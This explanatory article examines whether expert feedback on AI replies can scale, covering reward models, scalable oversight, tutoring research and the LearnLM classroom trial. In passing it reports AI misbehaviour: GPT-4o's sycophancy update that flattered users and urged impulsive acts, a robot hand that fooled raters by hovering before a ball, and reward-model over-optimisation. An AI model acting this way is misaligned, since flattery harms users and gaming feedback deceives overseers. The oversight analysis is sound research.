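# Can Expert Feedback on AI Reach Ordinary Users? Direct Supervision, Distillation and Scalable Oversight

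## What expert-supervised feedback is, and two meanings of "scale"

In expert-supervised one-on-one feedback, a qualified person checks, corrects or comments on an AI system's replies to one particular user, such as a pupil, patient or client. The AI system is usually a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next and that its developers have trained further on human judgements of its answers. Supervision can make the replies safer and more useful, but it takes an expert's time in every conversation, and there are far fewer experts than users. Whether its benefits can reach people who have no expert depends on what the expert contributes and how much of that contribution still works after the expert leaves.

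An example from a British classroom shows the parts of expert-supervised feedback. In May and June 2025, Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform for schools, had a language model called LearnLM draft messages to pupils, and human tutors read every draft before it was sent. One pupil, asked for the chance that it would not snow, chose option C, one half, which was wrong. LearnLM's draft misread option C as 0.3 and asked whether the pupil meant that snow and no snow were equally likely. The tutor corrected the figure, pointed out that the chance of snow was not a half, and ended with a new question: "What do snow and not snow need to ADD to make?" This case is not typical, as *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports factual errors in only five of 3,617 drafts.

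The tutor's rewrite did three things. It corrected the model's output, so the pupil never saw a false statement. It taught the pupil, because the new question leads to the rule that the two chances add up to one, which the pupil can use later without a tutor. It also produced a possible training signal for the model, because the platform stored the draft beside the message the tutor sent. The researchers used these pairs to audit LearnLM's drafts, but a developer could also use them to train a model, since each pair shows which of two replies to the same pupil an expert preferred.

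An expert's edit often makes one of these contributions without the others. When a tutor deletes an emoji, the output improves slightly but the pupil learns nothing. Another tutor in the trial liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM could not do because its instructions held no information about past sessions. Her greeting improves the message for that pupil, but it is poor training material because a model that copied it would greet strangers as if it had met them before. A correction helps one person once, and a lesson stays with the person who learned it and anyone that person teaches. Only the training signal can change what the model writes to people the expert never meets.

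### How feedback trains a language model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*, collected replies from novice tutors, experienced teachers and language models to primary-school pupils' mistakes. In one conversation, a pupil says that 15 − 6 is 11. The novice tutor praised the effort. GPT-4, then one of the leading models, mistakenly congratulated the pupil on a correct answer. The teacher, who wrote a new reply rather than editing GPT-4's, said that the pupil was almost there and counted down six numbers from 15 to reach 9.

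A developer can use the teacher's reply in two ways. One is as a demonstration for the model to imitate. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make a reply like the teacher's more probable after a conversation like this one. The other is as part of a comparison, in which a judge marks the better of two replies. Comparisons usually take less work than demonstrations because choosing between two answers is easier than writing a good one.

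Comparisons also make it possible to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a human judge would. In the usual form, the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean a probability of one half, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the judges' actual choices. The language model is then trained by reinforcement learning. It writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

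By this last stage no expert needs to read the individual answers. This makes the method attractive, but it also means the model learns to satisfy an imitation of the judge, which can repeat the judge's mistakes and add new ones. Training too hard against the imitation can raise the scores it gives while the real judge's opinion of the answers falls, a failure known as over-optimisation. The human judges can also be fooled. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, describes a system that was meant to grasp a ball with a simulated hand but learned to hover the hand in front of the ball. This looked like grasping to the people who gave the feedback, so a perfect imitation of them would have approved it too.

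Distillation of feedback, in the sense that matters here, means using a limited stock of expert feedback to make a model reproduce the expert's judgement or behaviour without the expert. The stock may consist of demonstrations, comparisons or written criteria, and the result may be a model that answers as the expert would or one that grades as the expert would. (Engineers also use "distillation" more narrowly, for training one model on another model's outputs.)

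Experts can also explain how they choose an answer instead of supplying the answers themselves. Wang and colleagues worked with four experienced mathematics teachers over several months to write down how they decide on a reply. The teachers infer what kind of error the pupil has made, choose a strategy, and decide what the strategy is meant to achieve. The researchers then put such decisions into GPT-4's instructions and asked other teachers to compare its replies with the novice tutor's original, on a scale from −2 to 2. When raters judged which reply they would rather send, GPT-4 alone averaged 0.54. It averaged 0.95 with an expert's decisions for that conversation, 1.02 with its own decisions about the same three things, and 0.32 with randomly chosen decisions. The teachers' own replies scored 1.26.

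The figure of 1.02 suggests that, for this model, a scheme experts had worked out once helped about as much as an expert's decision in each case, which matters to anyone short of experts. The evidence is thin, though, because teachers judged only 40 pairs of replies per model and nobody measured what pupils learned. Wang and colleagues also warn that such a scheme condenses the expert's knowledge, so people who follow it may get an incomplete picture. In later work with newer methods, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compares the three-step scheme from the interviews with accounts of expert practice that a language model drew from the tutoring conversations.

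### Two meanings of "scale"

"Scaling" expert feedback can mean two things. The first is serving more people at the same difficulty. Any teacher can see that 15 − 6 is not 11, and the mistake is no harder to correct for the ten-thousandth pupil than for the first, but teachers have limited time. The second is judging work that is too hard for the overseer to judge alone. A reviewer who reads a large change to a computer program may miss a security hole that the author has hidden in it, even with nothing else to review.

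Scalable oversight, in its usual sense, involves this harder kind of judging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills relevant to the task. Methods include having an AI assistant point out flaws to a human judge, or having two AI systems argue opposite sides to the judge.

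Later definitions keep this core idea. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, write about giving human feedback to models that may be superhuman, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes the shared aim as letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones. But BlueDot Impact says the field has no clear consensus on what the term covers. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker begins with training models to match human judgements, then extends the term to the continued monitoring of a whole system in use.

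In "Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem" (July 2024), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that the more central case is an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a human would eventually understand, but only after spending far more time than anyone has. Oversight techniques would then be useful for reducing the human time that good judgements take. He objects to thinking only about actions that humans cannot understand, and says people often reason badly about the subject because they neglect this difference.

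Shlegeris's idea of a budget for each action can be written as an inequality. Suppose that the overseers have B hours for N outputs, so that each output gets B/N hours on average, and that a sound judgement of one output takes t hours. Then supervision is adequate only if t is no greater than B/N. This condition can fail because more users raise N or because harder work raises t, which is presumably why the two problems are so easy to confuse. The remedies differ. If experts can already give the judgement, a model that reproduces it saves their time, however large N becomes. If the work is beyond them, there is no sound judgement to reproduce, and the overseers first need help that brings t within the time they have. Such help would also let the same people judge more outputs, so the two problems overlap. Shlegeris also grants that for sufficiently subtle actions "too expensive to check"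 and "impossible to check" amount to the same thing, since the checking would use up the budget of the entire project.

He also distinguishes oversight with too little throughput, which yields too few judgements for the money, from oversight with too much latency, which yields judgements too late. Latency matters a good deal in one-on-one work. If a tutor corrects a message overnight, the correction is still useful training material, but the pupil has already gone home with the wrong answer.

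Much of the disagreement about expert feedback comes from confusing the two meanings of scale. Someone who points out that teachers cannot read every message has shown that teachers have too few hours, not that the AI's work is beyond their understanding. Replying that a model can learn to grade as teachers do addresses the shortage of hours, but gives no reason to trust that model on questions too hard for the teachers. Both people may be right, and they will keep disagreeing as long as each thinks the other is talking about the same problem.

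### Bloom's 2 sigma problem

Education faced the shortage of expert hours long before language models existed. Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, reported experiments by two of his doctoral students at the University of Chicago, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who randomly assigned pupils to one of three kinds of teaching for eleven lessons over three weeks. Some pupils learned in an ordinary class of about 30. Others learned in a class of the same size with "mastery learning", in which pupils take short tests to show what they have missed, then do corrective work and take a second test. The rest had a good tutor, alone or with one or two other pupils.

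The average tutored pupil finished about two standard deviations above the average of the ordinary class, ahead of 98% of its pupils. (A standard deviation, or sigma, measures how widely scores spread around their average.) With mastery learning, the average pupil finished about one standard deviation above. Bloom concluded that most pupils can reach a level that few do, but that tutoring is "too costly for most societies to bear on a large scale". He therefore wanted to find methods of group teaching that work as well as a tutor, and his own approach was to combine cheaper measures. One of his students raised the gain to about 1.6 sigma by combining mastery learning with a few hours of work, at the start of the course, on what pupils had forgotten from the previous one.

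The cost has remained a problem, but the two sigmas have not held up as a general estimate. Paul von Hippel, a professor of public affairs, re-examined the dissertations in *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024). He found that the experiments were sound and the effects real, but that the size of the effects depended heavily on the experimental conditions. The tests covered only the three weeks' material, on topics chosen because the pupils did not know them. Tutored pupils also had extra quizzes with feedback and, in Burke's study, about an hour more teaching a week. The mastery-learning pupils, who had feedback and retesting but no tutor, gained about 1.1 standard deviations, so von Hippel attributes roughly half of the two-sigma effect to those features and 0.9 to the tutoring.

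Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found smaller effects still. One from 1982, two years before Bloom's paper, put the average effect of tutoring at 0.33 standard deviations. The effect was 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 on broad standardised ones. A 2020 meta-analysis of randomised studies found an effect of 0.37, and von Hippel notes that none of its 96 studies showed a two-sigma effect. An effect of 0.37 moves an average pupil up by about 14 percentile points, which is a large gain by the standards of education research but far below Bloom's 48.

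Even this describes mostly small programmes. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024) pooled 265 randomised trials in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, published in *Review of Educational Research* in June 2026, and found an average effect of 0.42 standard deviations. Among American programmes that used standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. Part of the decline may be statistical, because small studies often choose pupils who resemble one another, which narrows the spread of scores and inflates the effect. But larger programmes also gave each tutor more pupils and each pupil less tutoring, and recent studies suggest that programmes often carry out their plans less well as they grow. Kraft and colleagues observe that schools expanding tutoring on a limited budget have to choose between keeping to the design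 that worked and reaching more pupils.

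## The argument that expert supervision cannot be multiplied

Bloom thought tutoring too costly for most societies to provide on a large scale, and an expert behind every conversation with a chatbot would cost far more. Written out in steps, the argument that expert supervision cannot be multiplied goes like this:

1. Good feedback on an AI's replies needs an expert in the matter at hand.
2. Each review takes some of that expert's time.
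3. Use of AI systems grows much faster than the supply of experts.
4. Experts cannot review fewer replies, or review them faster, without losing what made the review valuable.
5. Therefore most users will never have expert-supervised feedback.

The conclusion that most users will never have an expert is about supervision itself, not what a model might learn from it. The further conclusion that most users will never benefit from an expert requires another premise, which needs its own defence.

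### How many experts full review would need

A short formula gives the size of the problem:

experts needed = (users × messages per user per week × share reviewed × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × review hours per expert per week)

The number of experts needed is the weekly reviewing work in minutes divided by the minutes one expert can give each week. ChatGPT is a convenient test because OpenAI publishes its number of users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, gives 1.2 billion a week, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) still gives "more than 1.2 billion" in December. The other inputs are assumptions: ten messages per user per week, one minute per review, and 30 hours of reviewing per expert per week. Reviewing every message would then take 12 billion minutes a week. At 1,800 minutes per expert, OpenAI would need about 6.7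 million experts, or about 6,700 to review one message in a thousand.

Ten messages is probably too low. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025, or about 26 each. One minute is also short for a medical question. But many messages need no expert. Chatterji and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, classed about 10% of messages as requests for tutoring or teaching and 1.9% as about relationships and personal reflection. The table changes one assumption at a time.

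| Assumption changed | Experts needed |
|---|---|
| None (every message, ten per user, one minute each) | 6.7 million |
| 26 messages per user | 17 million |
| Five minutes per review | 33 million |
| Only requests for tutoring or teaching | 670,000 |
| Only messages about relationships and personal reflection | 127,000 |
| One message in a thousand | 6,700 |

The share of cases that experts must review depends partly on the AI. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the whole arrangement to qualify as 76% reliable, humans would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Each system gave a confidence level with its verdict,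 and the most likely explanation for the difference is that Sonnet 5's confidence was the better guide to its mistakes. If those two shares applied to ChatGPT's messages, the lower one would require about 640,000 fewer experts. But even Sonnet 5 needed human review of nearly a third of its cases to meet a target 3.5 points above its success rate alone.

The supervision would also cost far more than OpenAI takes in. Twelve billion minutes a week is 200 million hours, which at an assumed $30 an hour (low for a doctor) comes to $6 billion a week, or $78 billion a quarter. OpenAI takes in about $10 billion a quarter, according to its finance chief, as cited by Mediasat. For a single user, however, ten minutes of expert time a week costs $5, or about $22 a month, which is close to the $20 price of ChatGPT's Plus plan. More than 100 million people already pay for ChatGPT in some form. Supervising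 only them would take some 560,000 experts, a huge but conceivable workforce. So the argument's conclusion about "most users" depends on who can pay as well as on how many experts exist.

The part of the growth premise that concerns use is well supported. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly users at its developer conference, a year before the figure of 1.2 billion. On the same assumptions, 800 million users need 4.4 million experts, so one year's growth added about 2.2 million to the requirement. Messages have grown faster than users. Chatterji and colleagues count 451 million a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many. The world's population of some eight billion limits growth in users, but output per user can keep multiplying. OpenAI now sells personal agents, called dots, that act without waiting for a prompt, so the amount they produce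 no longer depends on how much anyone types.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the growth argument in mathematical form. His condition is again that the reviewing load, the number of outputs times the time for each, must fit the hours available. If each year the load grows by a fixed percentage g and hiring adds a fixed number of reviewers, the load eventually exceeds capacity, however much is spare at the start, because compound growth always overtakes linear growth. If capacity is otherwise constant, doubling it once delays that point by ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years. The delay is 2.6 years at 30% growth, and less than five months at the rate ChatGPT's messages grew in the year to June 2025.

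Naito calls this condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and he meant it for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone may submit work. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the hospital controls its own caseload. A tutoring service could also escape the result, but only by turning away the pupils its tutors can't handle. The result also fails if the number of experts compounds as fast as the load. These exceptions make little difference for ChatGPT today, since full review would need millions of people even if use stopped growing. Growth matters mainly because it would keep the number of reviewers from catching up.

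### Whether users' ratings could replace experts

Users are the cheapest substitute for experts, and they already rate ChatGPT's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI gave those ratings a new role in training GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the updated model within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account.

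OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals together, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs data, and also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its information. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made the shift worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

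Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on real users, seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced model designers talk to each new version at length, and some of them said this one "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly mentioned sycophancy, which OpenAI had no pre-launch test to track. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the users' approval, and decided to launch the model.

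The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring early use, staff could see a problem with the model's behaviour. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI later said the launch was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the people who had talked to the model.

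The episode is evidence against replacing experts with users, but it is weaker evidence than it may appear. OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The testers were experts in how the model ought to behave, not in mental health, and they sensed a change without identifying the danger. OpenAI was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when the problem became clear. The same kind of data had misled the company in a small test, where it was used as a general measure of liking, but it may have helped the company correct its mistake after the full release.

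Users' ratings seem to catch some faults and miss others. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a cook can tell whether a recipe failed. But someone whose reckless plan the model has just praised has no such sign, and may give the highest rating to the most harmful reply. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that users prefer "fluent, agreeable, and confidence-inducing outputs" even when these make them less sceptical and encourage them to rely too much on the AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that replies to people seeking information or advice got consistently higher quality ratings, both from users and on an automated measure of satisfaction. But someone who asks a question often does not know the answer, whereas someone who asks for an email can read and judge it, so high ratings for answers may reflect either good answers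 or unnoticed errors.

The premise that good feedback needs an expert holds only when users cannot see a fault in an AI's response or are pleased by the fault. These cases include much of medicine, counselling and teaching, where people most want supervision.

### Throughput, latency and the price of a judgement

OpenAI's testers judged a whole model rather than approving users' messages one by one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the product's weekly users at 500 million. If the company had heeded the testers, a few people's time would have protected all of those users from that version. Each review does take expert time, but the number of reviews need not rise with the number of messages. How much time is enough depends on what the review is for. Shlegeris's distinction between throughput (how many judgements the budget buys) and latency (how long each takes to arrive) is useful here.

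The capacity formula measures only throughput. A service can have enough experts on average and still answer too late. Imagine one tutor whose pupils' messages arrive at random, and who takes a minute over a typical review but sometimes much longer. In the simplest model of a queue, the average delay, including the review, is

delay = minutes per review ÷ (1 − share of time the tutor is busy).

A tutor who is busy half the time returns messages after two minutes on average. If the tutor is busy 90% of the time, the average is ten minutes, and a child may have given up by then. If every tutor spent only half the time reviewing, the number of experts needed would rise from 6.7 million to more than 13 million. Letting any free tutor take any message would shorten the wait a great deal, but the pupil would meet a stranger each time.

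Shlegeris gives two further reasons to care about delay. AI agents get less done when they must wait for approval, and a model that learns continuously from its overseers' verdicts learns less well when those verdicts arrive late.

When a developer collects judgements to train a model, their quality may matter more than their number. Shlegeris asks how much a very powerful model will learn from each label, his word for a verdict from the overseer. If larger models learn more from each label, developers might do best to buy far fewer labels and pay far more for each. He presents this as an open question that people neglect.

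In a week, the 6,700 experts from the worked example could give 12 million one-minute verdicts or make 200,000 one-hour investigations. The quick verdicts may be more useful if hurried experts make random mistakes, because those tend to cancel out over a large sample. But if hurried experts all make the same mistake, such as trusting confident prose, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to write confident prose. In that case the one-hour investigations are better, because they give experts time to look up the facts.

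Patent offices provide some evidence of how time pressure affects experts' work. After certain promotions, examiners get fewer hours for each application. Research that Naito cites found that they then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less likely to be valid on average. Promotion presumably does not make examiners less knowledgeable, so the shorter time probably explains the change.

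The claim that experts cannot review a smaller share of answers, or review them faster, without weakening supervision is therefore more convincing about speed than about sampling. A developer collecting training data loses little by using a small number of careful judgements. An expert who reviews one user's message does not directly protect another user from a wrong answer, but reviewing a sample can reveal faults that the developer then fixes for everyone.

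### Vigilance and automation bias

Even if OpenAI hired 6.7 million experts, their supervision could still fall short. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names five bottlenecks in human supervision. Only one of them, limited attention and throughput, is clearly about how much work people can get through. The others are biased judgement, contested values, difficulty reasoning about what would otherwise have happened, and work beyond the reviewer's expertise. Adding reviewers does not by itself fix the attention problem either, because each new reviewer faces the same dull task.

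Reviewing an AI tutor's messages would be dull work because factual errors are rare. Tutors in the LearnLM trial reported one in only about every 720 drafts. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,800 messages a week would come across two or three. According to the research that Naito reviews, people check less when errors are rare, and they miss a disproportionate share of them.

Lapses of this kind are hard for an organisation to notice. Suppose an AI writes a million replies, 1,000 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. They stop 900 and let 100 through. If their attention fades and they catch only half, they stop 500 and let 500 through. A manager who counts the errors that reviewers report would see the number fall by almost half, and could easily conclude that the AI had improved. Naito also argues algebraically that the institution learns only of the errors it detects.

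A related failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. The broadest evidence on how people perform with such suggestions is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, and in more than 95% of the combinations the human made the final decision. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

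The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research group that ran the same design on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

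This supports expert supervision for as long as the expert is the better judge. It also means an ordinary check can start to make results worse as the AI improves, unless reviewers learn where the AI is still weak. The finding may not generalize far, because the AI systems date from before mid-2023, many of the participants were students or paid online workers, and most of the tasks asked people to choose among fixed options. On tasks where people created something, such as a text, the combinations had a small advantage of 0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rewriting a tutor's message is closer to these tasks than to picking out a fake review.

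In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) blame the experiments more than the people in them. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten of the papers included any condition in which participants learned whether each answer was right. With this feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of human and AI alone, compared with 0.17 below without it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its suggestions, with scores of 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test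 this.

If seeing the results of their decisions helps people judge when to trust an AI, as it seems to, then how a company organises review matters a good deal. A tutor who stays with one pupil sees the next answer and learns whether the last message helped, while a reviewer who approves whichever message comes next in a queue of millions never finds out. Pooling reviewers is the efficient way to staff a large service, but it would remove this feedback.

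Reviewers also need the power to act on what they notice. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer must understand when to intervene and have the control to do it. They warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility but not the power. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers could report that a model felt wrong, but they did not decide whether to launch it.

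### Disagreement, missing context and tacit judgement

Experts often disagree, partly because they make mistakes. If two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). A majority vote among three such experts is right about 97% of the time. But it would triple the number of experts needed for ChatGPT, to 20 million, and would not correct mistakes that the experts share.

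Other disagreements do not come from mistakes. One good teacher may give a struggling pupil a hint, while another waits because she thinks children learn by struggling a little longer. Polling more teachers would show which view is more common, but not which is right. Voudouris and colleagues are sensible to list contested values separately from biased judgement, because an organisation can train reviewers to avoid a bias but has to make a choice about values. Training a model can hide that choice. If half the experts prefer reply A and half prefer reply B, a standard reward model gives the two replies the same score, just as it would if every expert had found them equally good.

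A reviewer may also lack facts that only the user has. Chatterji and colleagues separate requests for information, where the right answer is the same for everyone, from practical guidance, which depends on the person. Their example is running. Any expert can check the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, but whether a training plan suits a runner depends on her fitness and injuries. If she forgot to mention a knee injury, a coach who sees only the transcript is as unlikely to know about it as the AI. Practical guidance was the most common use of ChatGPT in their data.

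Giving reviewers more of the user's history would help, but it would reduce the user's privacy. Chatterji and colleagues had software classify the messages they studied so that no human read them. Under full review, strangers would read every conversation, including those about illness and marriage. Giving the history to the model is also risky, since OpenAI saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made its sycophancy worse.

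Experts find some of what they know hard to put into words. OpenAI describes its testers' work as involving "judgment and taste", and when they warned about GPT-4o, they could tell that something had changed but could not say what. OpenAI gave more weight to good test results than to their vague unease. It has since promised to block launches based on such impressions even when the A/B tests look good. Putting the impressions into words is better still where experts can do it, but it is slow. The four mathematics teachers who worked with Wang and colleagues needed several months to describe how they respond to a pupil's mistake.

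An expert who cannot explain a preference can still express it through comparisons, but a model trained on those comparisons has to infer the reason. If experts keep preferring the less flattering of two replies, and that reply is also usually shorter, the model may learn to write shorter replies that are just as flattering.

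## When an expert approves every message

Under full review, an expert approves or edits every output before it takes effect. Engineers often call this keeping a human in the loop. The estimate that ChatGPT would need 6.7 million reviewers was based on the assumption that reviewing would be a good use of their time. Two studies from 2025, both involving Google, tested how much more an expert can do in the same time when an AI writes the drafts, and one of them also checked whether the expert's edits improved the drafts. In the first study, tutors approved messages while pupils waited, and in the second, doctors approved an AI's advice after the patient had left the conversation.

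### Live review in five British schools

Google and Eedi's LearnLM trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools, and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. The researchers first randomly assigned 91 pupils to static hints, which are short explanations written in advance for each wrong answer, and 74 to tutoring by text chat. Then, each time a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform chose at random between a tutor working alone and a tutor supervising LearnLM. The pupil's screen looked the same either way. Supervising tutors had to revise each LearnLM draft until they were happy to send it as their own.

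The second level of randomisation let the same pupils experience both kinds of tutoring, so a small trial could compare them without worrying much about differences between pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives these success rates, adjusted for how well each pupil was doing before the trial:

| After a wrong answer, pupils who then got right | Supervised LearnLM | Human tutor alone | Static hint |
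|---|---|---|---|
| The same question on a second try | 93.0% | 91.2% | 65.4% |
| Any further question in the unit, including the second try | 95.4% | 94.9% | 86.8% |
| The first question on the next topic | 66.2% | 60.7% | 56.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat hints at fixing the immediate mistake. On the next topic, where pupils had no help, supervised LearnLM led the human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better. Its lead over static hints is more certain, at 10.1 points with an interval from 4.6 to 15.4. Both leads rest on a single multiple-choice question that each pupil answered on the same day as the tutoring, so they are weak evidence of what pupils remembered a month later.

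According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, a behavioural scientist at Eedi who co-led the study, thinks LearnLM did so well because it followed its instructions to ask pupils to work out for themselves where they had gone wrong. She thinks the human tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it as fast as they could. One tutor said the AI gave the kind of feedback they would like to give if they had more time. The trial did not test Groot's explanation, but if she is right, LearnLM's advantage was patience rather than any knowledge the tutors lacked.

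### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unedited, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji. They edited or rewrote the rest, and the median change across all 926 edits was 59 characters. Pacing accounted for 44.3% of the edits, clarity for 33.6% and tone for 19.5%.

The pacing edits mostly dealt with LearnLM's tendency to keep asking questions. In one conversation, a pupil had reached the correct answer, and LearnLM's draft asked the pupil to explain it in their own words. The tutor gave the explanation instead. All five tutors the researchers interviewed raised this problem, and one said that pupils often got frustrated and lost interest in the question.

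The tutors' most common edit was to cut back the questioning that Groot credits with the gain in learning. The tutors and Groot may both be right, since questions can help a pupil until the pupil loses patience. But nobody measured how the edits affected learning, and some may have made pupils happier but reduced how much they learned.

The count of five factual errors comes from a review of the drafts that tutors had changed, so it excludes any error a tutor approved without noticing. Experienced mathematics teachers probably let few errors through, but five in 3,617 is a minimum for how often the model was wrong.

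The drafts were good partly because they drew on earlier expert work. Eedi has a library of more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option corresponds to a particular misconception. When a pupil chose a wrong answer, the platform gave LearnLM the question, the answer and the misconception that probably lay behind it. People matched wrong answers to misconceptions once, and every later conversation uses their work. A general chatbot has no such help when a user types in a homework question. The researchers also warn that little can be concluded from the results about subjects such as history or literature, where a wrong answer is harder to define.

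### How far drafting stretches one tutor

Tutors in the trial switched between supervising and tutoring within the same hour, so the researchers could not measure how many pupils a tutor could serve with each method. They later ran an informal simulation. Six tutors did their usual job while six others played pupils and opened a new conversation every minute. Each test stopped when the tutor pressed a button marked "HELP" or left a pupil waiting for more than a minute.

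Working alone, tutors could handle 2.3 conversations at once on average. With LearnLM drafting, they could handle 3.5, which is 52% more. But supervised conversations also lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes against 3.9, perhaps because of all those questions. The number of pupils a tutor can serve depends on both:

conversations per hour = 60 × conversations at once ÷ minutes per conversation

This gives 35.4 an hour for a tutor alone and 41.2 for a tutor with LearnLM, a gain of 16%. A service that needed 100 tutors to write every message would still need 86 to approve every message. If supervised conversations had been as short as the others, the gain would have been the full 52%. Most of the attention the AI freed went into longer conversations, which may have helped the pupils but did not let tutors reach many more of them.

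The researchers also estimated that having a tutor approve the AI's messages cuts the cost of a conversation from about £1.00 to £0.86, based on a typical British online tutoring rate of £35.29 an hour. The AI accounts for £0.0037 of that, and the tutor's time for the rest. A company that keeps the tutor saves 14%, while one that could do without the tutor would save more than 99%. Given that difference, it is not surprising that Eedi wants to move towards an AI that runs by itself and alerts a person when a conversation goes off track.

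### The model without its supervisor

The trial cannot show whether the AI could safely run by itself, because no pupil received LearnLM's drafts without a tutor's approval. The success rates therefore measure the model and the supervising tutor together. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, a summary from a Stanford initiative that reviews research on AI in schools, nevertheless takes the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

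The approval rate does not fill this gap, because it is measured per message. Tutors sent about three in four drafts unchanged, but a typical supervised conversation ran to about eight turns. If four of those were LearnLM's and edits fell at random, only about 31% of conversations (0.744⁴) would have had no edits. The true share may be higher, because edits probably bunched together: Eedi reports that the larger ones tended to come near the end. Still, many pupils would have had a different conversation without the tutor. An early edit also changes what the pupil says next, so some later drafts may have needed no change because a tutor had already put the conversation right.

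Without supervision, LearnLM might have done worse if pupils had given up in the middle of its questions, or about as well if the tutors' edits were mostly a matter of taste. Even the comparison with human tutors is slightly uncertain, because three of the five tutors interviewed said that reading LearnLM's drafts had taught them something about teaching. If they used what they learned when tutoring alone, the trial understates the difference between the two kinds of tutoring.

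Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second, larger trial in April 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it involves 1,525 pupils at ten British secondary schools. One group gets static content and another gets a human tutor without AI. The other two groups get AI tutors, one given only the current question and the likely misconception, and one also given the pupil's history of answers and mistakes. In both AI groups, a human tutor still reviews, edits or rejects every message. The trial can therefore measure whether having the pupil's history improves an AI's supervised teaching, but not how well the AI teaches without supervision.

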